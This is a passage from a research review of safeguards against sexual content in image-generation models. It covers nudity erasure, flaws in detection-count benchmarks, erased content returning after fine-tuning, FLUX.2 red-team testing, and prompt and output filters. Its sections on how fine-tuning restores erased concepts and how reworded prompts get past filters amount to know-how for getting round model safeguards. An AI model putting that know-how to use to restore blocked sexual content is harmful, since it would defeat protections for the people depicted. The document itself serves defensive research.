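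*SafeDiffusion-R1* instead scores pictures that the model makes during training. It uses the text and image vectors of HPS version 2, one of the reward models that favour attractive faces, so it could pass on that preference as well. It first averages the vectors of some safe descriptions and some unsafe ones, and takes the direction v from the unsafe average to the safe one. If a prompt's vector z_T points away from v, the method moves it towards safety before scoring the picture:

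z′_T = (z_T + αv) / ‖z_T + αv‖

The reward is z_I · z′_T, where z_I is the picture's vector and z′_T is the prompt's vector after the shift, with α set to 0.5. Without the shift, the reward for a prompt requesting a nude would be highest when the model drew one.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates several pictures for each prompt and compares them with one another:

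A_k = (r_k − average r) / standard deviation of r

If four pictures score 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.30, their values of A are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Training makes the last picture more likely and the first two less likely. A separate penalty keeps the model from changing too much. The prompts included about 1,900 on nudity and 7,100 on ordinary compositions, such as several objects in a given arrangement.

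Giving the model a safe target seems to matter. When the team only penalised pictures for matching unsafe text, the average NudeNet score on nudity prompts fell from 0.99 to 0.018. But FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from a reference set, rose from 91 to 167 (lower is better). With the steered reward, the NudeNet score fell to 0.002 and FID rose only to 99.

The abstract of *SafeDiffusion-R1* highlights 15 nudity detections and an 18.07% rate of inappropriate images, but these come from two different versions of the model. The percentage was measured with Q16, a broader classifier for offensive images.

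| Model | NudeNet detections on I2P | Inappropriate, all categories | Inappropriate, sexual category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 48.9% | 60.2% |
| Main version | 31 | 18.07% | 11.6% |
| "Unsafe Anchor" version | 15 | 33.43% | 27.18% |

The version with half as many exposed body parts had more than twice the rate of inappropriate images for sexual prompts, as measured by Q16. Q16 tends to flag too much, but it classifies the whole image.

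### How much the detection counts mean

A drop from 646 detections to 15 is a large improvement, but the ranking among the best methods is much less certain. NudeNet counts body parts, so a single nude can add several detections. Even if every detection were independent, chance could easily move a count of 18 by four in either direction, so 15, 18 and 23 are hard to tell apart.

Kim and colleagues counted only 209 detections for the same unedited model and the same 4,703 prompts, mostly because they didn't count feet, bellies or armpits. These account for 342 of the 646 detections in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, and leaving them out gives 304. Kim and colleagues also used a stricter confidence threshold, 0.75 instead of 0.6, which can explain at most the remaining drop from 304 to 209.

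The same adjustment gives a stranger result for the edited models:

| Model | *SafeDiffusion-R1*, all parts | *SafeDiffusion-R1*, without feet, bellies and armpits | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 646 | 304 | 209 |
| UCE | 182 | 62 | 71 |
| MACE | 109 | 34 | 74 |
| RECE, a successor to UCE | 66 | 18 | 68 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23 | 2 | 35 |

A stricter threshold should lower every count, but the counts for all four edited models are higher. The two teams may have used different copies of these models, different random seeds or different versions of NudeNet. AdvUnlearn removes 99% of these detections according to one paper and 83% according to the other, so comparing percentages within a paper avoids only some of the problems with raw counts.

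*OrthoEraser* (2026) also gives 646 for the unedited model, with identical counts for all eight body parts. Identical seeds and settings could produce this, or the papers' figures may come from a common source. Pham and colleagues got 743 for the unedited model, including 266 female breasts instead of 183.

Thresholds can also differ within one paper. *GEM* (2026), which adapts erasure to the type of model that includes FLUX, automatically blacks out anything in its printed pictures that NudeNet detects at a confidence threshold of 0.2, but counts only detections above 0.6 in its results. A picture can therefore count as a success and still be printed with a censored patch.

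### One seed for each prompt

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, examined another weakness of these tests, which often generate only one picture per prompt, from a fixed seed. They tested each edited model on 200 nudity prompts from the Six-CD benchmark, first with the benchmark's own seed and then with 20 others. A picture failed if a different detector, Open-NSFW2, scored it above 0.5.

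The overall failure rate hardly changed. For ESD it was 14% with the fixed seed and 12.75% with 20 seeds. What changed was which prompts seemed safe. The team took the prompts that had passed with the fixed seed and checked how often they produced nudity with the others:

| Method | Pictures with nudity, from prompts that had passed |
|---|---|
| ACE | 4% |
| ESD | 7% |
| MACE | 22% |
| UCE | 25% |
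| Forget-Me-Not | 55% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 55%" comes from Forget-Me-Not, which barely erases nudity. With the fixed seed, it failed on 152 of the 200 prompts, compared with 169 for the unedited model. The figures for the other methods are more informative.

Testing each prompt with one picture from a fixed seed can give a reasonable estimate of a model's average failure rate, but it can't show that a particular prompt is safe. A prompt that produces nudity 10% of the time has a 90% chance of passing such a test, but someone who generates 20 pictures from that prompt has an 88% chance of getting at least one failure.

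Komaei Koma and colleagues think erasure leaves these gaps because it trains on random starting noise, much of which wouldn't produce nudity anyway. They generate pictures from 20 noise samples, score them with NudeNet and train only on the four worst. Across the 4,000 test pictures, this reduced ESD's failures from 510 to 201 and ACE's from 491 to 60. People who checked 2,000 pictures from each method largely agreed with the automatic results.

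### Losing the person along with the nudity

A model can also score well on a nudity test because it has become bad at drawing people. A picture of an empty room, for example, would pass. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* warns that a low detection rate doesn't show that the pictures still contain a relevant scene.

Kim and colleagues tested for this with harmless prompts such as "a person depicted in plain profile portrait". For each picture, CLIP chose the best match from "person" and 80 unrelated objects. Their score is the share of pictures for which CLIP chose "person".

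| Method | Nudity prompts: pictures flagged | Harmless prompts: "person" chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 35.2% | 97% |
| ESD | 3.2% | 89% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 83% |
| MACE | 0% | 95% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.6% | 36% |
| STEREO | 0% | 11% |
| ReCARE, the team's own method | 0% | 94% |

STEREO eliminated detectable nudity, but its pictures of people were so degraded that CLIP seldom recognised a person in them. Human viewers could make out a figure in more of the pictures, so the 11% partly reflects poor image quality. Across methods and concepts, the scores correlated closely with human counts (0.905).

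The figures for AdvUnlearn are less reliable. When the team replaced CLIP with a similar model called SigLIP, they wrote that AdvUnlearn remained the weakest method, but their table gives it the highest score, 0.80, which may be a misprint for 0.08. Oddly, nudity also appeared in 23.6% of AdvUnlearn's pictures with ordinary prompts but in only 1.2% with prompts designed to defeat the edit. The paper's example pictures do show AdvUnlearn failing to draw a person, so the problem is probably real, though its size is doubtful.

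ESD's training objective would lead us to expect these losses, since people are among the things that distinguish nudes from other pictures. The usual precaution is to give the model harmless words to preserve, but the choice of words makes a large difference. Kim and colleagues tried several lists with STEREO and ran a detection program on its pictures of "a person". The program found people in 44% of the pictures when the preserved words were names of common objects, 64% when the word was "person" and 92% when it was "figure".

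ReCARE chooses the words automatically. It generates 500 pictures of nude people, uses CLIP to find words that match them, and removes those too close to nudity or irrelevant to it. It then trains the model to erase nudity while keeping its response to the remaining words:

E‖ε*(E) − ε_θ(E)‖²

Here E is a harmless prompt built from one of those words, ε* is the original model's estimate and ε_θ is the edited model's. Training takes about 28 minutes, and choosing the words adds less than two.

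This is a sensible way to keep people in the pictures, but it could also preserve how the original model depicts them. The list includes "woman", "lady", "girl", "model" and "posture". If the original model usually shows a woman posing for the camera, the loss penalises the edited model for showing her doing something else. DreamBooth's prior-preservation loss has the same drawback. Putting "woman" on UCE's preserved list likewise constrains the edit to keep everything the word contributes.

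### Why fewer exposed body parts don't mean less posing

NudeNet doesn't detect poses, so its count can be a poor measure of how sexualised a picture is. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) also counts exposed feet, armpits, bellies and men's chests as nudity, so a picture of a man swimming could add four detections.

Erasure methods are also not designed to change how a woman poses. They target the word "nudity", and their developers want everything else in the picture to stay the same. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe preserving the original layout while removing nudity as a strength of their method. But if that layout is itself sexualised, such as a woman posing on a bed, the edited model may keep it and only add clothes.

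Suppose a model makes 100 pictures of "a woman". In 10 she is nude and posing, in 40 she is clothed and posing, and in 50 she is busy with something. An edit that only adds clothes would reduce nudity from 10% to zero and leave posing at 50%. If the edit instead replaced the 10 nudes with a typical mix of the other pictures, posing would fall to 44%. Either way, the edit would look completely successful when measured with NudeNet, even though most of the sexualised default could remain.

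Erasure could still help with milder sexualisation. The text vectors for "nudity" and for suggestive poses may overlap, so pushing the model away from nudity might also push it away from those poses. The main version of *SafeDiffusion-R1* lowered the rate at which Q16 flagged images from sexual prompts, which is consistent with this, but Q16 doesn't separate posing from nudity. Comparing pictures from neutral prompts before and after the edit would show whether posing changed. Kim, Pham, Komaei Koma and their colleagues measured nudity, image quality and match to the prompt, but not posing or dress.

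### FLUX.2

Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the German company Black Forest Labs describes how it combined filtering and editing in FLUX.2, a family of open-weight models that people actually use.

The company filtered several categories of nude and pornographic material out of the pre-training data and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known images of child sexual abuse. It then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, though it doesn't name the technique. An outside company, Cinder, tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints before each of five open-weight releases.

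Cinder's tests covered sexual images of real people made without their consent and sexual images of children. They used about 3,800 prompts, some with uploaded pictures, and people judged the results. According to Black Forest Labs, safety fine-tuning reduced "vulnerabilities" by 77 to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints, and the released models had less than a tenth as many as other popular open-weight models.

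The order of the steps implies that the earlier checkpoints had already gone through the filtered pre-training. If so, filtering alone evidently left a lot to suppress, since those checkpoints still failed between about 4 and 50 times as often as the final ones.

Black Forest Labs commissioned the tests and chose what to publish. It says that it "tasked" Cinder with them but doesn't mention payment. Another tester, ActiveFence, calls Black Forest Labs its client in *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming*. Paid testing is normal and can be good, but outsiders can't check much of this result. The published chart shows each model's failure rate only relative to that of the worst model tested, Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers can't tell how often any model failed. A 98% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 1% or from 5% to 0.1%.

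The model card for the largest open-weight version, FLUX.2 [dev], describes a final outside test with about 2,800 prompts before release. It also says that the licence requires users to filter pictures or review them manually, and that Black Forest Labs may contact known deployers at random to check. Two of the smaller models have an Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such requirement.

The tests are relevant to serious abuse but provide little evidence about sexualised defaults, because Cinder's testers deliberately tried to make the models produce forbidden images, whereas defaults appear in response to ordinary prompts. For images of adults, the testers considered whether the person was undressed and still identifiable. The published results contain no figure for how often an ordinary prompt produces an anonymous, half-dressed woman.

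Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 on 16 July 2026, according to AIAL's *FLUX.3* (2026), an assessment of the company's training-data disclosure. Black Forest Labs (2026) says in the disclosure that it trained the model on more than a billion images, and describes the datasets as "safety-filtered". The disclosure confirms that the company still filters its data, but it can't show whether FLUX 3 behaves better than FLUX.2.

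The FLUX.2 tests also didn't cover models that had been fine-tuned or given a LoRA adapter. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models, but acknowledges that the evaluation couldn't measure this directly.

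## Why later fine-tuning brings erased content back

Black Forest Labs didn't measure whether FLUX.2's safeguards survive fine-tuning, but several research teams have tested this on other models. Much of the erased content often came back, even when the new training pictures were harmless. Researchers call this concept resurgence. Erasure persistence is how well a concept stays suppressed after further fine-tuning.

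Erasure usually stops certain words from triggering a concept but leaves much of the underlying representation in place. ESD and UCE change how the network responds to "nudity" and related words. The network still has to draw skin and torsos for pictures of swimmers, so most of what it needs to draw a nude remains in the weights. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used both methods to erase objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then brought them back in convincing detail with a little fine-tuning.

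That result is suggestive, but fine-tuning a model to restore an object might teach it the object afresh. DreamBooth can teach a model a new object from only a few photos, so a quick return doesn't prove that the old knowledge was still there. Training on pictures that don't show the erased concept is a better test, because anything that returns must then come from what the weights already held.

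### Training on other celebrities

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, gave the first systematic account of such tests. They used seven methods to erase 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object, or hateful and violent content from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then fine-tuned each resulting model for 1,000 steps on pictures of the same general kind that didn't show the erased content. After erasing the 100 celebrities, for instance, they trained on pictures of ten others.

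The table gives results for four of the methods. For celebrities, it shows how often a detector recognised the person named in the prompt. For harmful content, it shows how often Q16 flagged the picture.

| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Harmful content, before | Harmful content, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 95% | 55% | 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% | 32% | 88% |
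| MACE | 4% | 39% | 28% | 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 65% | 67% |

UCE had removed little of the harmful content to begin with, which may be why it looks very stable. On prompts that had produced inappropriate pictures at least 70% of the time, the edited model still produced them 65% of the time. Calling the training "unrelated" is also generous, since both sets of pictures show famous faces. Training on landscapes might have had less effect.

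Erased content can start to return after very little training. After MACE erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures were enough for the detector to recognise them 12% of the time. With only 50 pictures and 1,000 steps, the rate was 16%. Both results are for celebrities' faces, and the study didn't test nudity. Some of the 12% may predate the fine-tuning, since MACE left a recognition rate of 4% in the larger test.

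Erased objects occasionally appeared in response to other prompts too. In one example, a model with cars erased drew a car after fine-tuning when the prompt was for an aeroplane. This is similar to a sexualised default, where content appears that nobody requested. However, Suriyakumar and colleagues saw erased objects return this way for fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts, and never with three of the seven methods.

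### Nudity after training on cartoons

In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether fine-tuning brings back erased nudity. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD or a similar method called SDD, then fine-tuned the model for 5,000 steps on one of three sets of cartoon-style pictures: Pokémon, characters from *Naruto*, or 1,000 images selected from Danbooru. The team checked that none of the pictures contained nudity, though some from Danbooru were mildly suggestive.

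The table shows the percentage of pictures in which NudeNet found exposed breasts, buttocks or genitals. "All weights" means that both the erasure and the later training could change the whole image network, and "adapter" means that both used LoRA.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After Pokémon | After *Naruto* | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD, all weights | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
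| ESD, adapter | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| SDD, all weights | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD, adapter | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

Every edited model got worse after training on each dataset. Even training on the Pokémon dataset, which contains no people, raised the edited models' rates by 6 to 18 percentage points, though it lowered the unedited model's rate.

Many of the prompts behind these averages explicitly asked for nudity. The team also used clean prompts about people, which come closer to measuring a default. The unedited model produced nudity for 14% of these prompts, and the SDD adapter reduced this to 1%. Fine-tuning on Pokémon images then raised the rate to 5%, on *Naruto* images to 7% and on Danbooru images to 19%. The Danbooru increase may not all be erased content returning, since fine-tuning on the same images also raised the unedited model's rate from 14% to 23%. Kim,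 Choi and colleagues also warn against reading much into small differences, because NudeNet produces false positives.

They found a similar effect with signatures in FLUX.1, a newer model whose developer hasn't disclosed how it suppressed unwanted content. When prompts asked for a signed portrait, only 3% of the pictures had a signature. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on the Pokémon pictures, which contain no signatures, 25% had one.

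### Why the edit is easier to lose than the original habits

These results seem to conflict with the earlier watercolour example, in which fine-tuning on landscapes leaves the base model's way of posing women largely unchanged. If fine-tuning on new pictures doesn't change the original defaults, we might expect it to leave the edit intact too.

One likely reason for the difference is that pre-training has already adjusted the original weights to suit a huge range of pictures, whereas erasure moves some of them away from those values. Suppose a weight works best at 1.0 for the pre-training pictures, and erasure moves it to 0.2. For the new cartoons the best value is 1.1, and the loss is

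(w − 1.1)²

The slope of this loss, 2(w − 1.1), determines how strongly training pushes on the weight. It is −0.2 at the original value and −1.8 at the edited one, so training pushes the edited weight nine times as hard, back towards its original value. Training would therefore undo most of the edit before it did much else. This applies only to weights that the new pictures use, but a network has no separate set of weights for drawing nudes.

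This explanation fits the cartoon experiments, where nudity increased early in training, before the pictures took on much of the cartoon style.

Kim, Choi and colleagues found further evidence by training two adapters on the same five photos of trainers, one on top of the edited model and the other on top of the unedited model. They then attached each adapter to the unedited model and used an explicit prompt. The model produced harmful pictures 62% of the time with the first adapter and 32% with the second. The first adapter had apparently learned to counteract the edit while learning to draw the shoes.

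Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a proof for a much simpler model, in which the whole network is one matrix. Let C be the set of directions that erasure has set to zero, and let S be the set of directions in which the fine-tuning pictures push the weights. They show that

‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2σ_t √γ

Here P_C ∇L is the part of the training signal that acts on the erased directions, σ_t is the amount of noise, and γ measures the overlap between S and C. They argue that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable.

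The inequality is weaker than that, so the experiments are much better evidence than the proof. γ is the smallest overlap for any direction in S, so a single direction at right angles to C makes γ zero, and the inequality then rules nothing out. The inequality also shows only that training changes the erased weights, not that they return to their old values.

### Removing the edit during training

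If fine-tuning learns to counteract the edit, one solution is to take the edit away while fine-tuning takes place. Kim, Choi and colleagues store the edit as a separate LoRA adapter, Δ_safe. They detach it, train the new adapter Δ_new on the original weights W₀, and then put both together:

W = W₀ + Δ_safe + Δ_new

Δ_new is trained without the edit present, so it doesn't learn to counteract it. With SDD, this kept the nudity rate at 1.5% after fine-tuning on Pokémon and *Naruto* and 2.3% after Danbooru, compared with 21 to 39% for ordinary adapter training. It worked less well with ESD, where the rate rose from 4.5% to 8.5% after Danbooru. The pictures still matched their prompts about as well, and the model could still learn new subjects.

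The weakness is that whoever does the fine-tuning must have the unedited model and must put the safety adapter back afterwards. This is reasonable for a company that trains models on customers' pictures and never releases the weights. With an open-weight model, the method depends on every user's cooperation, and anyone who forgets to put the adapter back has a model with no edit at all. Kim, Choi and colleagues intend the method for companies and well-meaning users, and describe it as an intermediate solution.

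### Simulating the fine-tuning in advance

Other defences try to make the edit more durable, so that the developer doesn't have to rely on the user. In *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, Pan, Gao and colleagues assume the worst case, a user who wants the harmful content back. Their method separates clean and harmful pictures in the model's internal representation to make the harmful ones harder to recover.

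Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, mainly have an ordinary user in mind. Their method, ResAlign, repeatedly simulates fine-tuning while it erases nudity, and penalises any nudity that the simulation brings back. It minimises

H(θ) + αR(θ) + β[H(θ_FT) − H(θ)]

- θ stands for the model's weights and θ_FT for the weights after simulated fine-tuning.
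- H is lower the worse the model is at reconstructing explicit pictures.
- R penalises changes to harmless pictures.
- The term in square brackets is the harm that fine-tuning restores, and α and β set the balance.

Reducing this last term requires working out how a change in θ would affect θ_FT. Tracing that through every training step would take too much memory. ResAlign instead treats θ_FT as the weights that minimise the fine-tuning loss plus ½‖θ_FT − θ‖², a penalty for moving far from the start. For a single weight, a small change in θ changes θ_FT by 1/(1 + h) times as much, where h is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. If h is 3, a quarter of the change remains after fine-tuning. An edit therefore lasts best in weights that the new pictures don't strongly determine.

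The simulations use different pictures, learning rates and training methods, and run for 5 to 30 steps. After real fine-tuning on one dataset, the nudity rate was 22.7% without any simulation, 18.3% with a fixed one, 3.2% when the pictures varied, and 1.9% when the settings varied as well.

For the main comparison, Li, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of several edited models for 200 steps on harmless pictures from DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB. The nudity rates are for I2P's sexual prompts. The FID scores (lower is better) are for ordinary prompts before fine-tuning.

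| Model | Nudity before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 36.0% | – | – | 16.9 |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 16.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 18.3 |
| Pan and colleagues' method (one of two versions) | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% | 47.2 |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 18.2 |

AdvUnlearn's training against hostile prompts evidently gave it little protection against harmless fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues' method lost much of its effect too, and its image quality was far worse. ResAlign was clearly the most durable, though its rate still rose to 6.9% after training on DiffusionDB.

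ResAlign doesn't need the user's cooperation, but it assumes that their training resembles the simulations, if only loosely. The nudity rate stayed low for up to 500 steps, although the longest simulation had only 30, and with two fine-tuning methods that the simulations hadn't included. When Li, Gu and colleagues applied ResAlign to two popular community checkpoints, the nudity rates after LoRA training on the same collections were between 4.5% and 8.7%. The protection weakens as the share of explicit pictures in the user's dataset grows.

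### Leaving the stable parts of the model alone

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ask where in the network to put the edit. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each computing its own queries, keys and values. Fine-tuning changes some heads much more than others.

To find the stable ones, the team fine-tuned unedited Stable Diffusion on five harmless subjects, including a dog and a backpack, with DreamBooth, LoRA and a third method called Custom Diffusion. At intervals of 200 steps, up to 1,000, they recorded what each head produced for the same prompts and starting noise. For each head they found the eight directions that accounted for most of the variation in its output, and compared them with the original eight:

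similarity = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / 8

The columns of U₀ are the original directions and those of U are the directions after training. The similarity is 1 if both sets span the same space and 0 if they are orthogonal. The team also measured the change in each head's output strength as |log(new strength / old strength)|, so that doubling and halving count equally. A head ranks highly if its directions and strength stay steady in every training run, even the least favourable.

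Li, Xiong and colleagues then looked at models that had been fine-tuned after erasure. In these models, the outputs of the 30 most stable heads were closer to the original model's than those of other heads. The researchers interpret this as the stable heads drifting back towards their original behaviour and restoring the erased concept. But the published comparison gives distances only after fine-tuning, so the stable heads might already have been closer before it because erasure changed them less.

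Their method, SHACE, leaves those 30 heads unchanged during erasure by setting the training signal for their weights to zero, so the edit has to be made in the other weights. The erasure objective is similar to ESD's, with several prompts and example pictures for the concept.

Each edited model was fine-tuned for 200 steps on four photos of a dog to test whether the erasure lasted. The table shows how often prompts that tend to produce nudity still did so, with FID in brackets.

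| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% (33.0) | 50% (35.7) | 57% (34.2) |
| UCE | 28% (37.2) | 54% (36.5) | 53% (35.2) |
| Co-Erasing | 2% (35.4) | 30% (37.4) | 25% (35.6) |
| ResAlign | 12% (37.0) | 14% (37.2) | 14% (35.2) |
| SHACE | 2% (33.1) | 6% (35.8) | 4% (35.1) |

SHACE had the lowest nudity rates after both kinds of training, and its image quality was similar to the other methods'. Its pictures matched their prompts about equally well before and after fine-tuning. UCE reliably kept celebrities' names erased but lost much of its effect on nudity. A celebrity is closely tied to a name, which UCE can redirect, but a model can produce nudity from many different words.

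The gap between SHACE and ResAlign is less certain than the gap between either of them and the rest. All their nudity results are even percentages, which suggests 50 prompts per test. If so, 6% and 14% would mean three and seven pictures. ResAlign also starts at 12% here but at 0.1% in its developers' own test, partly because this test counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity.

It is also unclear whether the protected heads need to be the stable ones. In a test that erased guns, the model drew a gun for 34% of prompts after DreamBooth training if erasure could change every head. This fell to 6% when the 30 most stable heads were protected, and to 4% when 30 random heads or the 30 least stable were protected instead. For ordinary prompts, protecting some of the heads seems to be enough, whichever they are. Choosing stable heads helped only against one of two kinds of prompt designed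 to defeat the edit. Those prompts succeeded 16% of the time with the stable heads protected, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable.

SHACE is designed for users who train on something unrelated to the erased concept, and it doesn't require them to change how they train. The gun edit still held fairly well after 600 steps on the dog photos, with guns in 8% of pictures, but the team didn't report a longer test for nudity. Community checkpoints often go through several rounds of training on different subjects, which is a harder test than training on photos of one dog. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned edited models on ten concepts in succession and describe the erasure as unstable, but their study predates SHACE. No known method reliably prevents someone with the weights from deliberately restoring an erased concept.

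## Checking prompts and finished images

Anyone with a model's weights can undo an edit to them, but many people use image generators only through a website or an app. Without changing the weights, the company behind the service can refuse or rewrite their prompts, steer the picture while the model generates it, and inspect the result before showing it.

### Filtering and rewriting prompts

The simplest prompt filter is a list of banned words. A more flexible kind, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, describe, compares meanings. The text encoder turns the prompt p into a vector, and the filter compares it with the vectors of stored unsafe phrases. It blocks the prompt if, for any such phrase p*,

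S(p, p*) > τ

where S is the cosine similarity of the two vectors and τ is a threshold. With a low threshold, the filter might block a prompt for a poster about breast cancer. With a high one, it misses sexual requests in indirect wording. A refusal also shows users where the limit lies, so some of them reword the prompt until it gets through.

Neither kind of filter helps with sexualised defaults, because a prompt like "a woman on a park bench" is harmless.

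Rewriting prompts has more potential. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT turned vague requests into detailed prompts before passing them to the image model. If the new prompt describes a woman in a winter coat reading a newspaper, the image model has less to fill in. But the language model chooses those details and may add its own stereotypes. OpenAI acknowledges this risk, and that rewriting can change the meaning of the user's request.

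Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, change the prompt's vectors instead of its words. In their method, PromptSan, a classifier estimates the probability C that a prompt is harmful. If C is too high, one version of the method finds the pieces of the prompt that affect it most and adjusts their vectors in small steps:

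e_j ← e_j − η ∇L, with L = −log(1 − C)

Here e_j is the vector of one of those pieces, η is the step size, and L falls as the classifier's estimate of harm falls. The other version appends 20 vectors to the prompt. The team trained these vectors in advance so that both a text classifier and an image classifier would rate the result as safe.

On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detections fell from 659 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 43 with the first version and 38 with the second. Excluding detections of armpits, bellies and feet, the count fell from 364 to 25 and 13, respectively.

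That is surprising, because PromptSan changes only the prompts that its text classifier flags, and the text scorer that Schramowski and colleagues used rated only about 70 of the I2P prompts as toxic. If PromptSan had changed only those prompts, with one picture each, it would have had to remove almost nine detections per picture. Its classifier must therefore flag many prompts that look harmless.

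This could help against defaults, but the classifier may also flag many ordinary prompts about women. Xie and colleagues found that picture quality was similar to other methods' on 30,000 everyday captions. Those captions cover many subjects, so the result is only weak evidence about the quality of pictures of women.

### Steering the picture while it forms

Schramowski and colleagues introduced Safe Latent Diffusion in 2022, in the same paper as the I2P prompts. It adds a term to the usual guidance formula. In simplified form, the sampler uses

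ε(∅) + λ[ε(c) − ε(∅)] − μ[ε(s) − ε(∅)]

The first two terms are ordinary guidance towards the prompt c. The third moves the picture away from s, a fixed text that lists unsafe concepts, with strength μ. In the full method, μ varies across the picture and is zero where the picture isn't moving towards the unsafe text.

The method needs no training and only one extra noise estimate per step. In the PromptSan tests, one version reduced detections from 659 to 369.

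Safe Latent Diffusion relies on the image model's own idea of what the unsafe text looks like. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues instead used CLIP as an outside judge. At each step, their sampler predicts the finished picture x̂₀ and computes h, the cosine similarity between its CLIP vector and that of an unwanted concept. It then corrects the prediction if h reaches a threshold η:

x̂₀ − γ∇ log h(x̂₀) if h(x̂₀) ≥ η, otherwise x̂₀

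Adding the gradient would make the picture resemble the concept more, so subtracting it has the opposite effect. The team set η to 0.23 and the strength γ to 75. The correction does not change pictures that never reach the threshold.

They tested three versions on I2P prompts tagged as sexual, violent or harassing, and compared them with ESD, which edits the model's weights to remove nudity.

| Version | Concepts it steers away from | Pictures with nudity | Pictures flagged by Q16 |
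|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | – | 15.93% | 30.8% |
| SFW-single | "violence and nudity" as one phrase | 8.52% | 26.6% |
| SFW-SD | Those in Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 6.64% | 35.9% |
| SFW-multi | Violence, nudity, NSFW, harmful | 5.26% | 27.9% |
| ESD | – | 3.98% | 26.3% |

At each step, SFW-multi corrects for whichever of its four concepts matches best. It reduced nudity by two-thirds, to 5.26%. ESD had a lower rate, although the paper calls SFW-multi's the lowest of all the models tested. SFW-SD also reduced nudity, but it produced more pictures that Q16 classified as inappropriate. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues suggest that lower picture quality may have made some of these look disturbing.

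The side effects on harmless prompts were small. SFW-multi lowered the average aesthetic score for everyday captions from 5.08 to 5.00, compared with a drop from 5.09 to 4.69 for the I2P prompts.

Users can choose the concepts, so they could in principle set the sampler to avoid sexualised poses. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it may not work well. The early predictions are blurry, so CLIP may not recognise a pose until the layout is nearly fixed. Wolfe and colleagues also found that some CLIP models associate ordinary photos of female doctors and executives with sex, so the sampler might alter harmless pictures of women.

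### Inspecting the finished picture

An output classifier scores each finished picture, and the service withholds those that score above a threshold. Stable Diffusion's safety checker computes the picture's CLIP vector and compares it with the vectors of 17 unsafe concepts. If the picture's vector is too similar to any of these, the user gets a black image.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI trained a small model on top of a CLIP image encoder to recognise "racy" pictures (those that could contain nudity or sexual content). It first labelled each picture by whether its prompt seemed unsafe, but many of these labels were wrong because unsafe prompts often produced safe pictures. It then checked 1,024 pictures by hand to choose a cut-off score for a Microsoft image classifier, and used that classifier to correct the labels.

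The classifier also missed racy details that took up only a small part of a picture. To fix this, OpenAI trained it on harmless pictures with racy ones pasted over a fifth of their area. It also pasted harmless pictures into others in the same way, to keep the classifier from just learning to spot a pasted rectangle.

With these changes and a few others, the classifier caught 50 of 64 especially hard pictures, up from one. On a broader test set, it still caught about 88% of racy pictures, and the share of harmless ones it flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

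Even at the lower rate, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. If 100 of 10,000 pictures are racy, a classifier with those error rates would catch 88 of them and block about 1,030 harmless pictures. Raising the threshold involves the same trade-off as in filtering training data. OpenAI's test set may have been harder than everyday use, so there may be fewer false alarms in practice.

An output classifier can catch a sexualised default because it checks the image, whether or not the user asked for sexual content. OpenAI found such defaults in an early version of DALL·E 3. Innocuous prompts, including one for a person enjoying a picnic in the park, occasionally produced suggestive pictures. This happened with men too, but was more noticeable with women.

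Blocking these pictures would have denied users an image because of content they hadn't requested. So when the classifier flagged a picture, OpenAI's system reran the prompt and used the classifier to guide sampling away from racy content.

At launch, 0.7% of test prompts still produced unrequested racy or borderline content. The prompts were harmless but likely to provoke it, so the rate for ordinary prompts was probably lower. OpenAI didn't give the early version's rate and had also changed several other things, so the classifier's effect is unknown. These figures date from October 2023 and don't describe OpenAI's current image generators.

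### More false alarms for women

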